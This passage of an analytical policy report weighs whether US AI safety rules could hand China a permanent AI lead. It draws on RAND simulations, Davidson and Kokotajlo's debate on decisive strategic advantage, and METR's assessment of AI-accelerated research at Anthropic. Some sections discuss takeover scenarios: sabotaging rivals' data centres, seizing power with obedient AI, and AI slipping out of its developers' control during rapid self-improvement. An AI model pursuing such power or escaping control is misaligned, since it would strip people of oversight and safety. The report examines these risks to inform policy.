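To see how often gaps run away, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each and drew the parameters at random from wide ranges.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | What the technology gap does on its own, per year | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning from use | 0 to 1 |
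| ρ | Better technology leading to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | Strength of the hardware bottleneck | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | Income leading to more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| η | Output of an AI worker relative to a human one | 1 to 16 |

Sytsma based the range for λz on the spread of smartphones, and the range for λh on how long companies take to build chip factories and data centres. He found no precedent for β or ρ and used ranges that run from no effect to a dominant one.

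The upper limit of λx matters most, and it rests on several guesses. AI software currently improves as if compute doubled every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. Sytsma supposed that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after rivals copy the leader. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or 0.53, which he rounded down. If only a twentieth remained, the figure would be about 0.1. The calculation also gives the speed at which a gap widens, whereas λx is that speed per unit of existing gap, so the two are equal only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good.

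Sytsma counted how many runs ended in "DEA-100", a runaway gap in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from parity, this requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. With a 100-fold gap, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower produces in ten.

| Length of head start | DEA-100, fast capital | DEA-100, slow capital | Gap closing, fast capital | Gap closing, slow capital |
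|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% | 20% | 22% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% | 21% | 20% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% | 22% | 20% |

In the remaining runs the gap kept widening but was not yet large. After 20 years, the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common, but the gap still closed in about a fifth of runs. As in the one-line equation, the length of the head start had far more effect on the size of the gap than on whether it widened or closed.

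Of the 2,024 runs that reached DEA-100, 1,942 had self-reinforcing AI progress (a positive λx). Among the other 82, all but two got there through income and hardware. Those two relied on learning from use alone, which was rare because growing deployment usually ran into a hardware shortage.

The headline result, that about half of the runs reached DEA-100, depends heavily on the range for λx. Five-eighths of that range lies above zero, so roughly 2,500 of the runs assumed that AI progress reinforces itself. About 78 per cent of those reached DEA-100, against about 5.5 per cent of the other 1,500. If a reader put the probability of self-reinforcing progress at 10 per cent instead, about 13 per cent of runs would reach DEA-100. At 50 per cent, about 42 per cent would. These figures still rely on Sytsma's view of how strong the feedback would be if it existed.

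Even the fast route, with self-reinforcing AI, takes a median of about ten years in his shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, though some runs took only three. Without self-reinforcing AI, the median is about 14.5 years.

### What a follower could still do

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could escape after the leader's income reached five times its own. The follower could use "full-stack denial", which restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder to turn income into hardware. It could also use "ecosystem containment", which keeps the leader's AI out of other countries through technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on platforms. If China took the lead, these would be American policies. The table gives the share of DEA-100 outcomes that each policy prevented.

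| Policy | With self-reinforcing AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

Denial fails against self-reinforcing AI largely because Sytsma assumes it has little effect in that case. Even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06, while λx can be as high as 0.50. A follower that could cut off the leader's compute might do much better. The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs.

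He concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this when AI progress reinforces itself. In that case, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes if the follower acted early, twice as many as if it waited until the gap was fivefold. Without self-reinforcement, strength mattered more. Strong denial prevented three times as many bad outcomes as weak denial, and starting strong denial earlier made little difference.

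A follower might also miss the best moment to act. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, notes that AI progress could accelerate inside laboratories well before it affects the wider economy. If so, an income gap would be a late warning. Both of Sytsma's policies also work by slowing the leader. He doesn't test a follower that speeds itself up by investing more, which Americans would surely try as well.

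### What the RAND model leaves out

Sytsma's model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. If people remained important in production, wider use of AI would add less to output and the feedback would be weaker. The model also keeps every parameter constant for 20 years. If followers caught up faster as the gap widened, a runaway gap would level off at some very large size instead of growing forever.

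He leaves out trade in goods and services, alliances, third countries and lucky breakthroughs, any of which could help a follower. He also leaves out military force, which could hurt a follower, and accidents involving AI that its owners can't control, which could hurt everyone.

The fastest rate of technological catch-up in Sytsma's simulations is 0.30 a year, much slower than Gan's 10.6 per cent a month, which is equivalent to almost 1.3 a year. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since Sytsma's covers technology across a whole economy and Gan's only the best AI models. But if national economies could copy each other as quickly as AI companies do, far fewer of the simulations would end in dominance.

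The RAND report is also inconsistent about permanence. Its opening pages call falling behind "essentially permanent" once the feedback takes hold, but in the last chapter Sytsma denies claiming that outcomes are permanent, since conditions can change and rivals can in principle contest the lead. The later statement fits the evidence better, because a 20-year simulation with fixed parameters can't establish what happens after those 20 years.

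### Could the leader outgrow everyone else?

Tom Davidson makes a related argument about the size of economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today a larger economy doesn't necessarily grow faster. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times the size. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work. A country could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output and so still more AI and robots. Growth would speed up as the economy grew, which he calls superexponential growth.

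He illustrates it with the formula

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Y0 is the starting size of the economy, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. Under this formula, an economy's growth rate is k times its current size, so the bigger economy always grows faster. The table shows two economies with starting sizes of 1 and 0.8, using k = 0.01.

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
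|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 75 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |

The formula gives an infinite economy at time 100, so it can only describe a period before growth runs into physical limits. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly, and he calls his post speculative.

Davidson also considers the objection that countries that trade with each other should be compared as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs to produce more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks a leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take America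 to about 70 per cent. China might also pass half if it led, especially if the most advanced AI required a huge industrial build-up. But the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so a leading China would have to overtake the whole group.

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for instance, depend on specialised firms in several countries. A leader that cut off trade might temporarily lose two-thirds of its output. Davidson doubts this would stop a determined government, because a country whose economy was doubling every year or faster would soon recover. It could also separate from its trading partners gradually, or use the threat of separation to get better terms.

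He finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did during the twentieth century. The leader's own companies would help them, because selling AI abroad would be very profitable. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country, so American AI would end up showing German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Germany would then have those robots and the ability to make more of them.

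Davidson tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It would have to block sales that its companies wanted to make and accept lower output at first. He thinks this would most likely be done by an American-led group of allies that extended today's chip controls to shut out authoritarian countries, and he says a Chinese-led bloc could do the same if China led in AI. He also mentions the possibility that a small group could seize power and use obedient AI to run the country.

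Members of such a bloc might worry that a majority of them would later shut out the rest in the same way. Davidson thinks shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this fear, and that a single government wouldn't have the problem at home.

### A constant lag can look like a growing lead

The smaller economy in Davidson's example falls further and further behind in size, but it never falls further behind in time. It starts at 0.8, a size that the larger economy passed 25 periods earlier on the same curve. At time 90 the larger economy reaches 10, and the smaller one gets there at time 115, again 25 periods later. On a shared curve the ratio grows only because a fixed delay covers more ground as growth speeds up. In this formula

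ratio = 1 + (the leader's current growth rate × the lag)

For a lag of seven months, roughly the current gap between American and Chinese models, the ratio depends on how fast the leader's economy doubles.

| The leader's output is doubling every | Leader's size relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 |
| 2 years | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 1.4 |
| 1 month | 5.9 |

If nothing changes the curve, the follower reaches every level that the leader reached, seven months later, even as the ratio between them grows. A growing ratio therefore doesn't show that a lost lead could "never" be won back. Even the leader's advantage in size is temporary, since growth would eventually slow as technology approached its limits, and the follower would then catch up.

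For the loss to be permanent, the leader must use those seven months to stop the follower from making the same progress. Davidson's example is space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that used a temporary lead to claim the rest could keep its advantage after rivals had matched its technology. He isn't sure that a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim more than 60 per cent of the solar system, but even a proportional share would make the existing balance of power permanent. The leader could also use the time to buy up the world's compute, sabotage rivals' data centres or gain military control.

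### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme version a *decisive strategic advantage*. A country or company has one if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". According to *Counter Considerations on AI Arms Races*, people who want to win the AI race rarely use the term. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority" instead. In *Situational Awareness*, under "The Free World Must Prevail", the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that AI far beyond human ability would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

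A decisive strategic advantage would make a lost lead permanent, because the leader could stop anyone else from catching up. A decisive economic advantage in Sytsma's sense might not, since he doesn't claim that a much richer country could force others to obey it.

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to distinguish an economic lead from dominance over other countries. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment objected to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead economically would probably also develop the technology to destroy an opponent's ability to retaliate. That may be true in the long run, but the lead would have to last until the country had built that technology.

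*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even if AI could improve itself very quickly, it is unclear that the leader would gain a decisive advantage. Rivals might steal the leader's models, and rapid self-improvement would make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems. AI might also improve the leader's cyber defences, which would weaken the objection about theft, but nobody knows yet whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

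### Kokotajlo's reply to Davidson

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks Davidson overestimates diffusion. In 2019 he argued that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage even with fairly gradual AI progress, which he described as an industrial revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments was flawed, and offered an improved version.

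He replies to Davidson that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead would be worth about 50 years of ordinary progress. A rival that spent a year taking a product apart and learning to make it would be copying something long obsolete. Spies would also find less to steal, because AI systems would hold the important knowledge and wouldn't leak it as people do.

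Davidson answered that followers would also have AI, which should speed up copying as much as it speeds up invention. In the one-line equation, he expects f and c to rise together, while Kokotajlo expects f to rise faster than c. Kokotajlo replied that the follower's AI would be six months older, which during very rapid progress could make it 100 times slower at research. Davidson conceded that reverse engineering might then be too slow. But he expects the burst of software progress to end eventually, after which other countries would have AI about as good as the leader's.

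The leader would therefore have to turn its software lead into physical power before the burst ended, and this depends on how fast factories and robots can build more of themselves. Davidson made a rough calculation for a company with $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before its rivals catch up. If the capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion the rest of the world owns. If it doubled once a year, as he originally estimated for the period just after AI matched human abilities, it would reach about $1.7 trillion. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because the AI that finishes the software burst would be much better than the AI that starts it.

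Kokotajlo is more confident that the leader would win in time, partly because he expects it to use those months to sabotage its rivals. But during the exchange he abandoned one of his own examples, in which Israel was six months ahead in AI with 5 per cent of the world's compute and the United States had more than ten times as much. He decided that the United States would catch up quickly. By the same reasoning, a Chinese lead would be vulnerable for as long as the United States kept a large advantage in compute.

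## Whether those conditions hold today

A lost lead would become permanent only if being ahead helped the leader pull further ahead faster than rivals could copy it, and only if rivals had no other way to overtake, such as a large advantage in compute. Until November 2026, almost everything known about this feedback came from the AI companies' own statements. Then METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its findings from inside Anthropic.

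### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR spent 11 weeks going through Anthropic's data on training compute, staffing and the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and attributes perhaps 80 per cent of it to AI. But METR also cautions, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Most of the gain comes from people using it as an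 assistant.

The doubling is an uncertain estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. An older Epoch AI analysis offers a partly different explanation. It found that progress on three of four measures had sped up since 2023, and that two straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep, which a new type of model can produce without any feedback.

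Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the recent faster rise in Anthropic's scores is not a single jump, because three unreleased models newer than Mythos continue it. The public models alone would also fit a single jump, with Mythos, and the old pace otherwise. One year of data from one company isn't enough to show how long the faster rise will last.

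Anthropic has changed its position too. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI helps the company make two years of ordinary progress in one. In August it judged that the acceleration was still below this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed it. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, but most of the researchers concerned at both organisations lean towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

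On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. A forecast has replaced the earlier finding of no sustained doubling, and readers can't check the forecast because Anthropic has not published the figures behind it. Because Anthropic is about to sell shares, it has reasons to make its progress look fast, but also legal reasons not to exaggerate.

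Other companies report similar trends with less outside scrutiny. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose what to work on. It wants a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. On OpenAI's test of research skills, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7. Zhao Zhimin (2026), in *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？*, warns against taking the higher score to mean that AI is 57.9 per cent of the way to recursive self-improvement (RSI), since OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks or how they are weighted. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", as quoted in therandomarchivist's personal blog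 post *2027*.

### What a doubled pace implies

If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must speed up the researchers themselves by far more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. AI assistance mainly speeds up the methods, so they must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. She estimates two to three times. Finding better methods also takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

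speed of finding methods = √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that it would now take closer to ten times, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. At the report's earlier growth rates, fivefold a year for hardware and 2.6-fold for methods, methods would have to improve 3.7 times as fast, which requires nearly 14 times the labour.

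Anthropic employees who use the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That fits Cotra's arithmetic, but the figure comes from informal polls, and METR finds such self-reports hard to interpret. Cotra's argument also gives a reason to doubt that the acceleration will last. As discoveries get harder, the labour gain has to keep growing to hold the faster pace, so progress would slow again if the gain stopped at 12 times.

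The same polls allow a rough estimate of *f*, the rate at which a lead compounds in the previous section's simplest model. A few months earlier, employees had reported half as large a gain with Mythos 5. If the interval was four months, researchers at a rival with equal compute and models four months behind would get a sixfold gain instead of a twelvefold one, so they would find methods 71 per cent as fast. Because both sides share hardware growth, the rival's overall progress would be about 80 per cent as fast as the leader's. It would lose a further 0.2 months each month, so the four-month gap would grow by about 5 per cent a month.

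Copying currently seems to close gaps faster than that. Under Gan's square-root rule, a Chinese company with a sixteenth of the compute would progress at a quarter of the American pace on its own. To hold the lag at seven months, copying must close about 11 per cent of it every month (0.75 / 7). On these figures, f is less than half of *c*, the rate at which copying closes a gap. The employees may well be overstating their gains, which would make f smaller still. But a sharp fall in copying could push *c* below f.

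### Do improved systems get better at improving?

Published experiments give clearer evidence than company data, though on a narrower question, because researchers can keep everything else fixed. Wang Lingyi's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes a system called AIDE² that found seven improvements to its own code while running for eight days without supervision. Another method let a model with 27 billion parameters edit its own weights, and the model's score on unfamiliar mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

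Zhao notes that nobody has shown that the improved AIDE² is better at producing the next improvement, which recursive self-improvement requires. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Qingsong Wen's 2026 survey of the field, finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make later ones. The studies don't yet show that improvement reliably accelerates. In one study that Wang cites, testing whether proposed changes had worked took between 75 and 94 per cent of the cost.

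These are mostly small systems outside the leading companies, so they can't refute what METR saw at Anthropic. They do suggest a bottleneck in deciding whether an apparent improvement is real, the part of research that is hardest for AI. METR saw no significant bottleneck likely to take effect within a year, but its researchers changed their minds about this several times and are not confident.

### Is copying getting harder?

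Anthropic now tries to keep information about its research process from rivals. It redacted METR's findings to avoid speeding up other developers, and co-founder Sam McCandlish said that disclosing what drives the acceleration would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The three internal models in METR's data finished training between July and October, and outsiders cannot distil them while they remain unreleased.

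Access to released models is less clear-cut. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to everyone but blocks most cyber and biology work on it. Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, is available only to vetted organisations. Yet Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic is giving more companies access to Mythos, including some abroad. Fable's cyber restrictions also leave most of its coding ability open to copying, and coding matters most to AI research.

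The tighter defences have not yet shown up in the measured lag either, which was six to seven months in late November. If Chinese companies had kept their old pace while American ones doubled theirs from October 2025, a seven-month lag would have grown to about nine and a half months after a year. That difference is within the measurement error, and the rest of the American industry has probably sped up less than Anthropic. The lag is still worth tracking because it would grow if the feedback in America began to outpace copying, but the change would appear late in public models because companies keep their newest models in-house.

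### How far Chinese companies have automated research

No outsider has examined a Chinese AI company the way METR examined Anthropic, so there is no Chinese figure to compare with the doubled pace. Zhao describes a system at Kuaishou, a short-video company, in which AI agents help propose changes, write code and test new versions on live users. Automating research for a commercial product like this may be easier than automating the training of a frontier model. Thorbecke reports that the Chinese industry puts significantly more resources into agents, but also that a DeepSeek paper co-written by founder Liang Wenfeng calls agents' behaviour potentially "untrustworthy".

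Chinese companies have the tools to go further. Their models are closest to the frontier in coding, and several of the companies have used Claude for parts of their research. If they get as much from a model as Anthropic's staff do, AI probably helps them about as much as it helped American researchers in the spring.

But compute limits how much Chinese companies can gain from using AI in their research. Under the square-root formula, a company with a sixteenth of its rival's experiment compute needs 16 times the effective labour to find methods equally fast. Qian may be right that Westerners underestimate Chinese work on self-improvement, but nothing public suggests a labour advantage of that size. Much of the AI help also comes from American models, and a company that relied on them would lose some of that help if American progress stopped.

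### Steady progress with copying

If a rule left American developers six months behind China and Congress then repealed it, their ability to catch up would depend on how AI progresses.

In the first course, AI keeps improving at a roughly constant rate and companies go on copying each other. American developers could catch up by copying Chinese models and by using their larger supply of compute. If they copied as fast as Chinese companies do now, and Chinese companies, with nobody ahead to copy, progressed at a quarter of the American pace, the six-month lag would disappear in about six months. If China had somehow matched American compute, the lag would instead halve every six and a half months.

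The lag has stayed between four and 14 months through several changes in how companies train models, which supports this course. Abiri expects leads to keep eroding this way. Anthropic's acceleration is evidence against this course, but the lower figure of 1.4, which includes other companies, suggests that progress is still roughly steady across the industry.

### A short burst that levels off

AI might instead speed up research sharply until a shortage of compute, data or checkable ideas slows it again. For example, the leader's progress might run at four times its normal speed for six months and then return to normal, with the follower going through the same burst six months later.

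| Moment | Lead, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|
| China enters the burst | 6 |
| China's burst ends and America's begins | 24 |
| America's burst ends | 6 |

The American lag would be back to six months after a year, but at its widest the gap would equal two years of ordinary progress. Whether the loss became permanent would depend on what China did during those months. It might gain a military advantage or disrupt American data centres, as Kokotajlo expects a leader to do. If China took no such step, the Americans would reach the same level and could then use their compute to overtake it.

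Davidson expects the software burst to end eventually. Epoch AI found a milder version of this pattern in reasoning models, a jump followed by a new steady trend. The main theoretical support for Davidson's expectation is Cotra's point that discoveries get harder. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, which is evidence against it, but a limit may not show before a company gets close to it.

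### A sustained burst with copying shut off

Cotra calls it a reasonable default that AI will speed researchers up more and more as it improves, so each model would shorten the wait for the next. She writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Mowshowitz similarly thinks such an extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who uses Anthropic's figures. By those figures, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's models made the ratings behind the figures. Todd extrapolates that Claude will lead the research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

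If copying also stopped, a lag would grow even between countries with equal compute. At the 5 per cent a month estimated above, a six-month lag would grow to 11 months after one year and 20 after two. At 15 per cent, it would reach about 36 months after one year.

American compute could still overcome feedback of the first size. The danger is that feedback grows much stronger. In Kokotajlo's scenario, a follower six months behind might do research 100 times more slowly than the leader, and having 16 times as much compute speeds up research only fourfold. The evidence for feedback that strong comes from forecasts. Anthropic's data support the claim that research is starting to accelerate, though its staff still direct the work. A permanent lead would also require copying to fall close to zero, but companies still learn from one another's released models.

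### Slow accumulation of hardware and deployment

A lead could also grow without self-improving AI, through Sytsma's loop of income, hardware and wider use. Anthropic's finances show part of that loop. TV3's *Nauji „Anthropic“ DI modeliai* reports that the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and that the company has committed $895 billion to computing.

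The accounts also show why the loop may not keep accelerating. Anthropic lost $567 million that quarter because it paid more for short-term computing capacity, and its growth slowed because of competition from OpenAI and from cheaper models, many of them Chinese. When customers switch to a competitor, the leader has less income to put back into the loop.

How a six-month lag would change over time depends more on Sytsma's parameters than on any current measurement. In his example of a slowly widening gap, the lag doubles about every four and a half years, so it would reach one year after the first doubling and two years after about nine years. In his example of a slowly closing gap, half the lag would remain after 32 years. Sytsma presents accumulation as one possible route to a permanent lead, and recommends tracking how fast deployment and hardware investment grow and how much companies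 learn from use.

On this course, rules on users and data centres would matter more than rules on frontier developers. This course is also the slowest, so the United States would have years to notice a widening gap and respond.

### When a delay does the most damage

A delay matters more the closer it comes to the point when AI takes over most AI research. The table uses the same assumptions as the steady course and shows how many months behind the United States is at that point. Under the rule, it ends up six months behind.

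| Time from repeal to automated research | 16 times China's compute, copying continues | 16 times China's compute, no copying | Equal compute, copying continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 months | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 6 months | None | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | None | None | 1.7 |
| 24 months | None | None | 0.5 |

With equal compute and no copying, the lag would stay at six months however early the repeal came. In every other case, a rule repealed two years before automation would leave almost no lag, while a rule still in force when automation arrived would carry its full delay into the period that followed. A pause in 2023 would have left years to recover, but if Todd is right about 2027, a long pause now might not.

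Early research automation would also favor the United States, because its lead in chips is large today. AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if America enforces its chip controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. It thinks weak enforcement would reduce a slight American lead in 2027 to almost nothing by 2030, while strong enforcement could preserve a lead beyond 2035. If research automation comes in the 2030s, China would be in a much stronger position, whatever America does about safety rules now. Lawmakers should therefore worry most about long delays if they expect automation early, and more about chips if they expect it late.

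On either view, a short delay isn't dangerous by itself. A five-day delay loses five days whether it happens in 2026 or at the threshold. If progress were very fast, more would happen in those days than happens in five days now, but the delay would put China ahead only if the two countries were already within a week of each other.

### What the strong claim needs

A rule could permanently end the American lead only if Chinese developers reached automated research first. They are about seven months behind on public models, and further behind if in-house models are counted. On the earlier estimates, American developers would have to lose at least 6.5 months, and perhaps 13 or more, for China to draw ahead. That delay would also have to come shortly before automated research was reached.

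China would then have to extend its lead with less compute than the US. A lead in AI would give China more research labour, but under Cotra's formula the lead would grow only if that advantage in labour exceeded the American advantage in compute. If the gain from AI doubles every four months, as Anthropic's polls roughly suggest, a lead of L months multiplies labour by 2 to the power L/4. The table gives the lead China would need, assuming no copying.

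| American compute advantage | Lead needed if the gain doubles every 4 months | Lead needed if it doubles every 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 1.5 months |
| 3 times | 6 months | 2.5 months |
| 5 times | 9 months | 3.5 months |
| 16 times | 16 months | 6 months |

If China had a sixteenth of America's compute, a six-month Chinese lead would shrink unless AI's contribution were growing more than twice as fast as the polls suggest. Opponents of regulation should worry about the case in the top row. If Beijing set up the single national project that the AI Futures Project considers, the American compute advantage might fall to about twofold, and America's unaided lead to two or three months. A rule that delayed American developers by seven months could then give China a four-month lead that would keep growing. For that to happen, the United States would also have to leave its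 own compute scattered and fail to tighten chip controls throughout. So far, China has spread its chips among many companies rather than pooling them in one project, and the country has nearly 1,000 language models.

Finally, China would have to stop others from catching up. Its companies would need to stop publishing their weights, and Beijing's proposed export controls would help keep those of the largest models private. That would stop copying, but American companies could continue their own research. To keep them behind permanently, China would have to obtain more compute than they have, sabotage their data centres or gain enough military power to stop them. Almost all of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and are made on equipment from the United States and its allies, so China would have to do this while depending on a supply chain that its rivals could cut. An invasion of Taiwan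 would change that, but American safety rules don't affect whether one happens.

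## Weighing a lost lead against the harm a rule prevents

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has come close to stating premise 6. When he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson). He was talking about weapons and staff work, not safety laws, but anyone who rejects a safety law because of China is making the same comparison. Hegseth did not estimate the size of either risk.

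### A break-even test

Suppose a rule lowers the probability of some serious harm by h and raises the probability of a permanent Chinese lead by c. Leaving aside its ordinary costs, the rule is worth having if

h × size of the harm > c × cost of a permanent Chinese lead

Nobody has measured any of these four quantities, though the earlier sections help estimate c. That quantity is the extra chance that China reaches automated AI research first because of the rule, multiplied by the chance that its lead would last.

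American developers would have to lose between 6.5 and 13 months for China to draw ahead. The table models this threshold as a bell curve centered on a best guess of ten months, with a standard deviation of five months. It also assumes a one-in-ten chance that a Chinese lead would become permanent, because China would have to shut off copying and overcome a large disadvantage in compute. It counts the release hold as half a month of research delay, to allow for lost revenue and user feedback. All these inputs are illustrative.

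| Rule | Research delay | Extra chance that China gets there first | Break-even h if the harm is as bad as a permanent Chinese lead | Break-even h if the harm is a hundredth as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | 5 days | 0.2 points | 0.02 points | 2 points |
| Six-month release hold | Half a month | 0.6 points | 0.06 points | 6 points |
| One-year pause | 12 months | 63 points | 6 points | Impossible |

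The pause is about 70 times as long as the delay from reporting duties, but it adds over 300 times as much risk. The first few days of delay shorten a lead that is still months long, while the later months of a pause fall in the range where the two countries may be level. One can therefore consistently support several light rules and oppose a pause. The risks in the table apply only if the delay is still in force when AI takes over research. A pause that ended a year or two before then would do far less damage.

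The bell curve implies that China has only a 2 per cent chance of getting there first without any rule, which may be too low. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, a leading AI scientist at Alibaba, gave at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years. FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), testimony to a House committee published by a hawkish Washington think tank, reports his estimate. Widening the curve until China's chance is 20 per cent doubles the extra risk from reporting duties to 0.4 percentage points and cuts the extra risk from the pause to 36 points, but does not change the ranking of the rules.

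### What decides each case

Reporting duties add so little risk that the case for them depends almost entirely on whether they do any good. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, thinks rules that halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe for 1 per cent of training costs would probably be worth it. If that chance were 4 per cent, halving it would cut it by two points, which meets the threshold in the last column. The objection that companies will file the reports and change nothing is therefore stronger than the objection about China.

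The effect of a release hold depends mainly on whether research continues during it and how long it lasts. The binding tests that Amodei endorsed in June 2026 follow the model of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Abiri cites the FDA as proof that regulators can speed up, because its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress began modernising the system in 1992. But even 9.9 months is longer than the observed American lead of about seven months. An AI review of that length would leave the best public Chinese models ahead of the best public American ones, although American companies would still have better models in-house.

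The case for a one-year pause depends on the one-in-ten chance that a Chinese lead would last. If the chance were one in a hundred, the pause would need to lower the risk of an equally bad harm by only 0.6 percentage points, and if it were one in two, by about 32. The case depends just as much on the size of the harm. On these numbers, preventing a cyber attack or industrial accident on an ordinary scale could not justify the pause, so its supporters have to rely on catastrophes comparable to a permanent Chinese lead, such as humanity losing control of AI.

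### Two losses that nobody could reverse

Both sides say the loss they fear would be permanent. Abiri argues that developers could not recall, repair or contain a highly capable AI whose goals had gone wrong, so they would have only one chance to get it right. An irreversible harm deserves extra weight because it removes the chance to correct a mistake, but here that applies to both losses.

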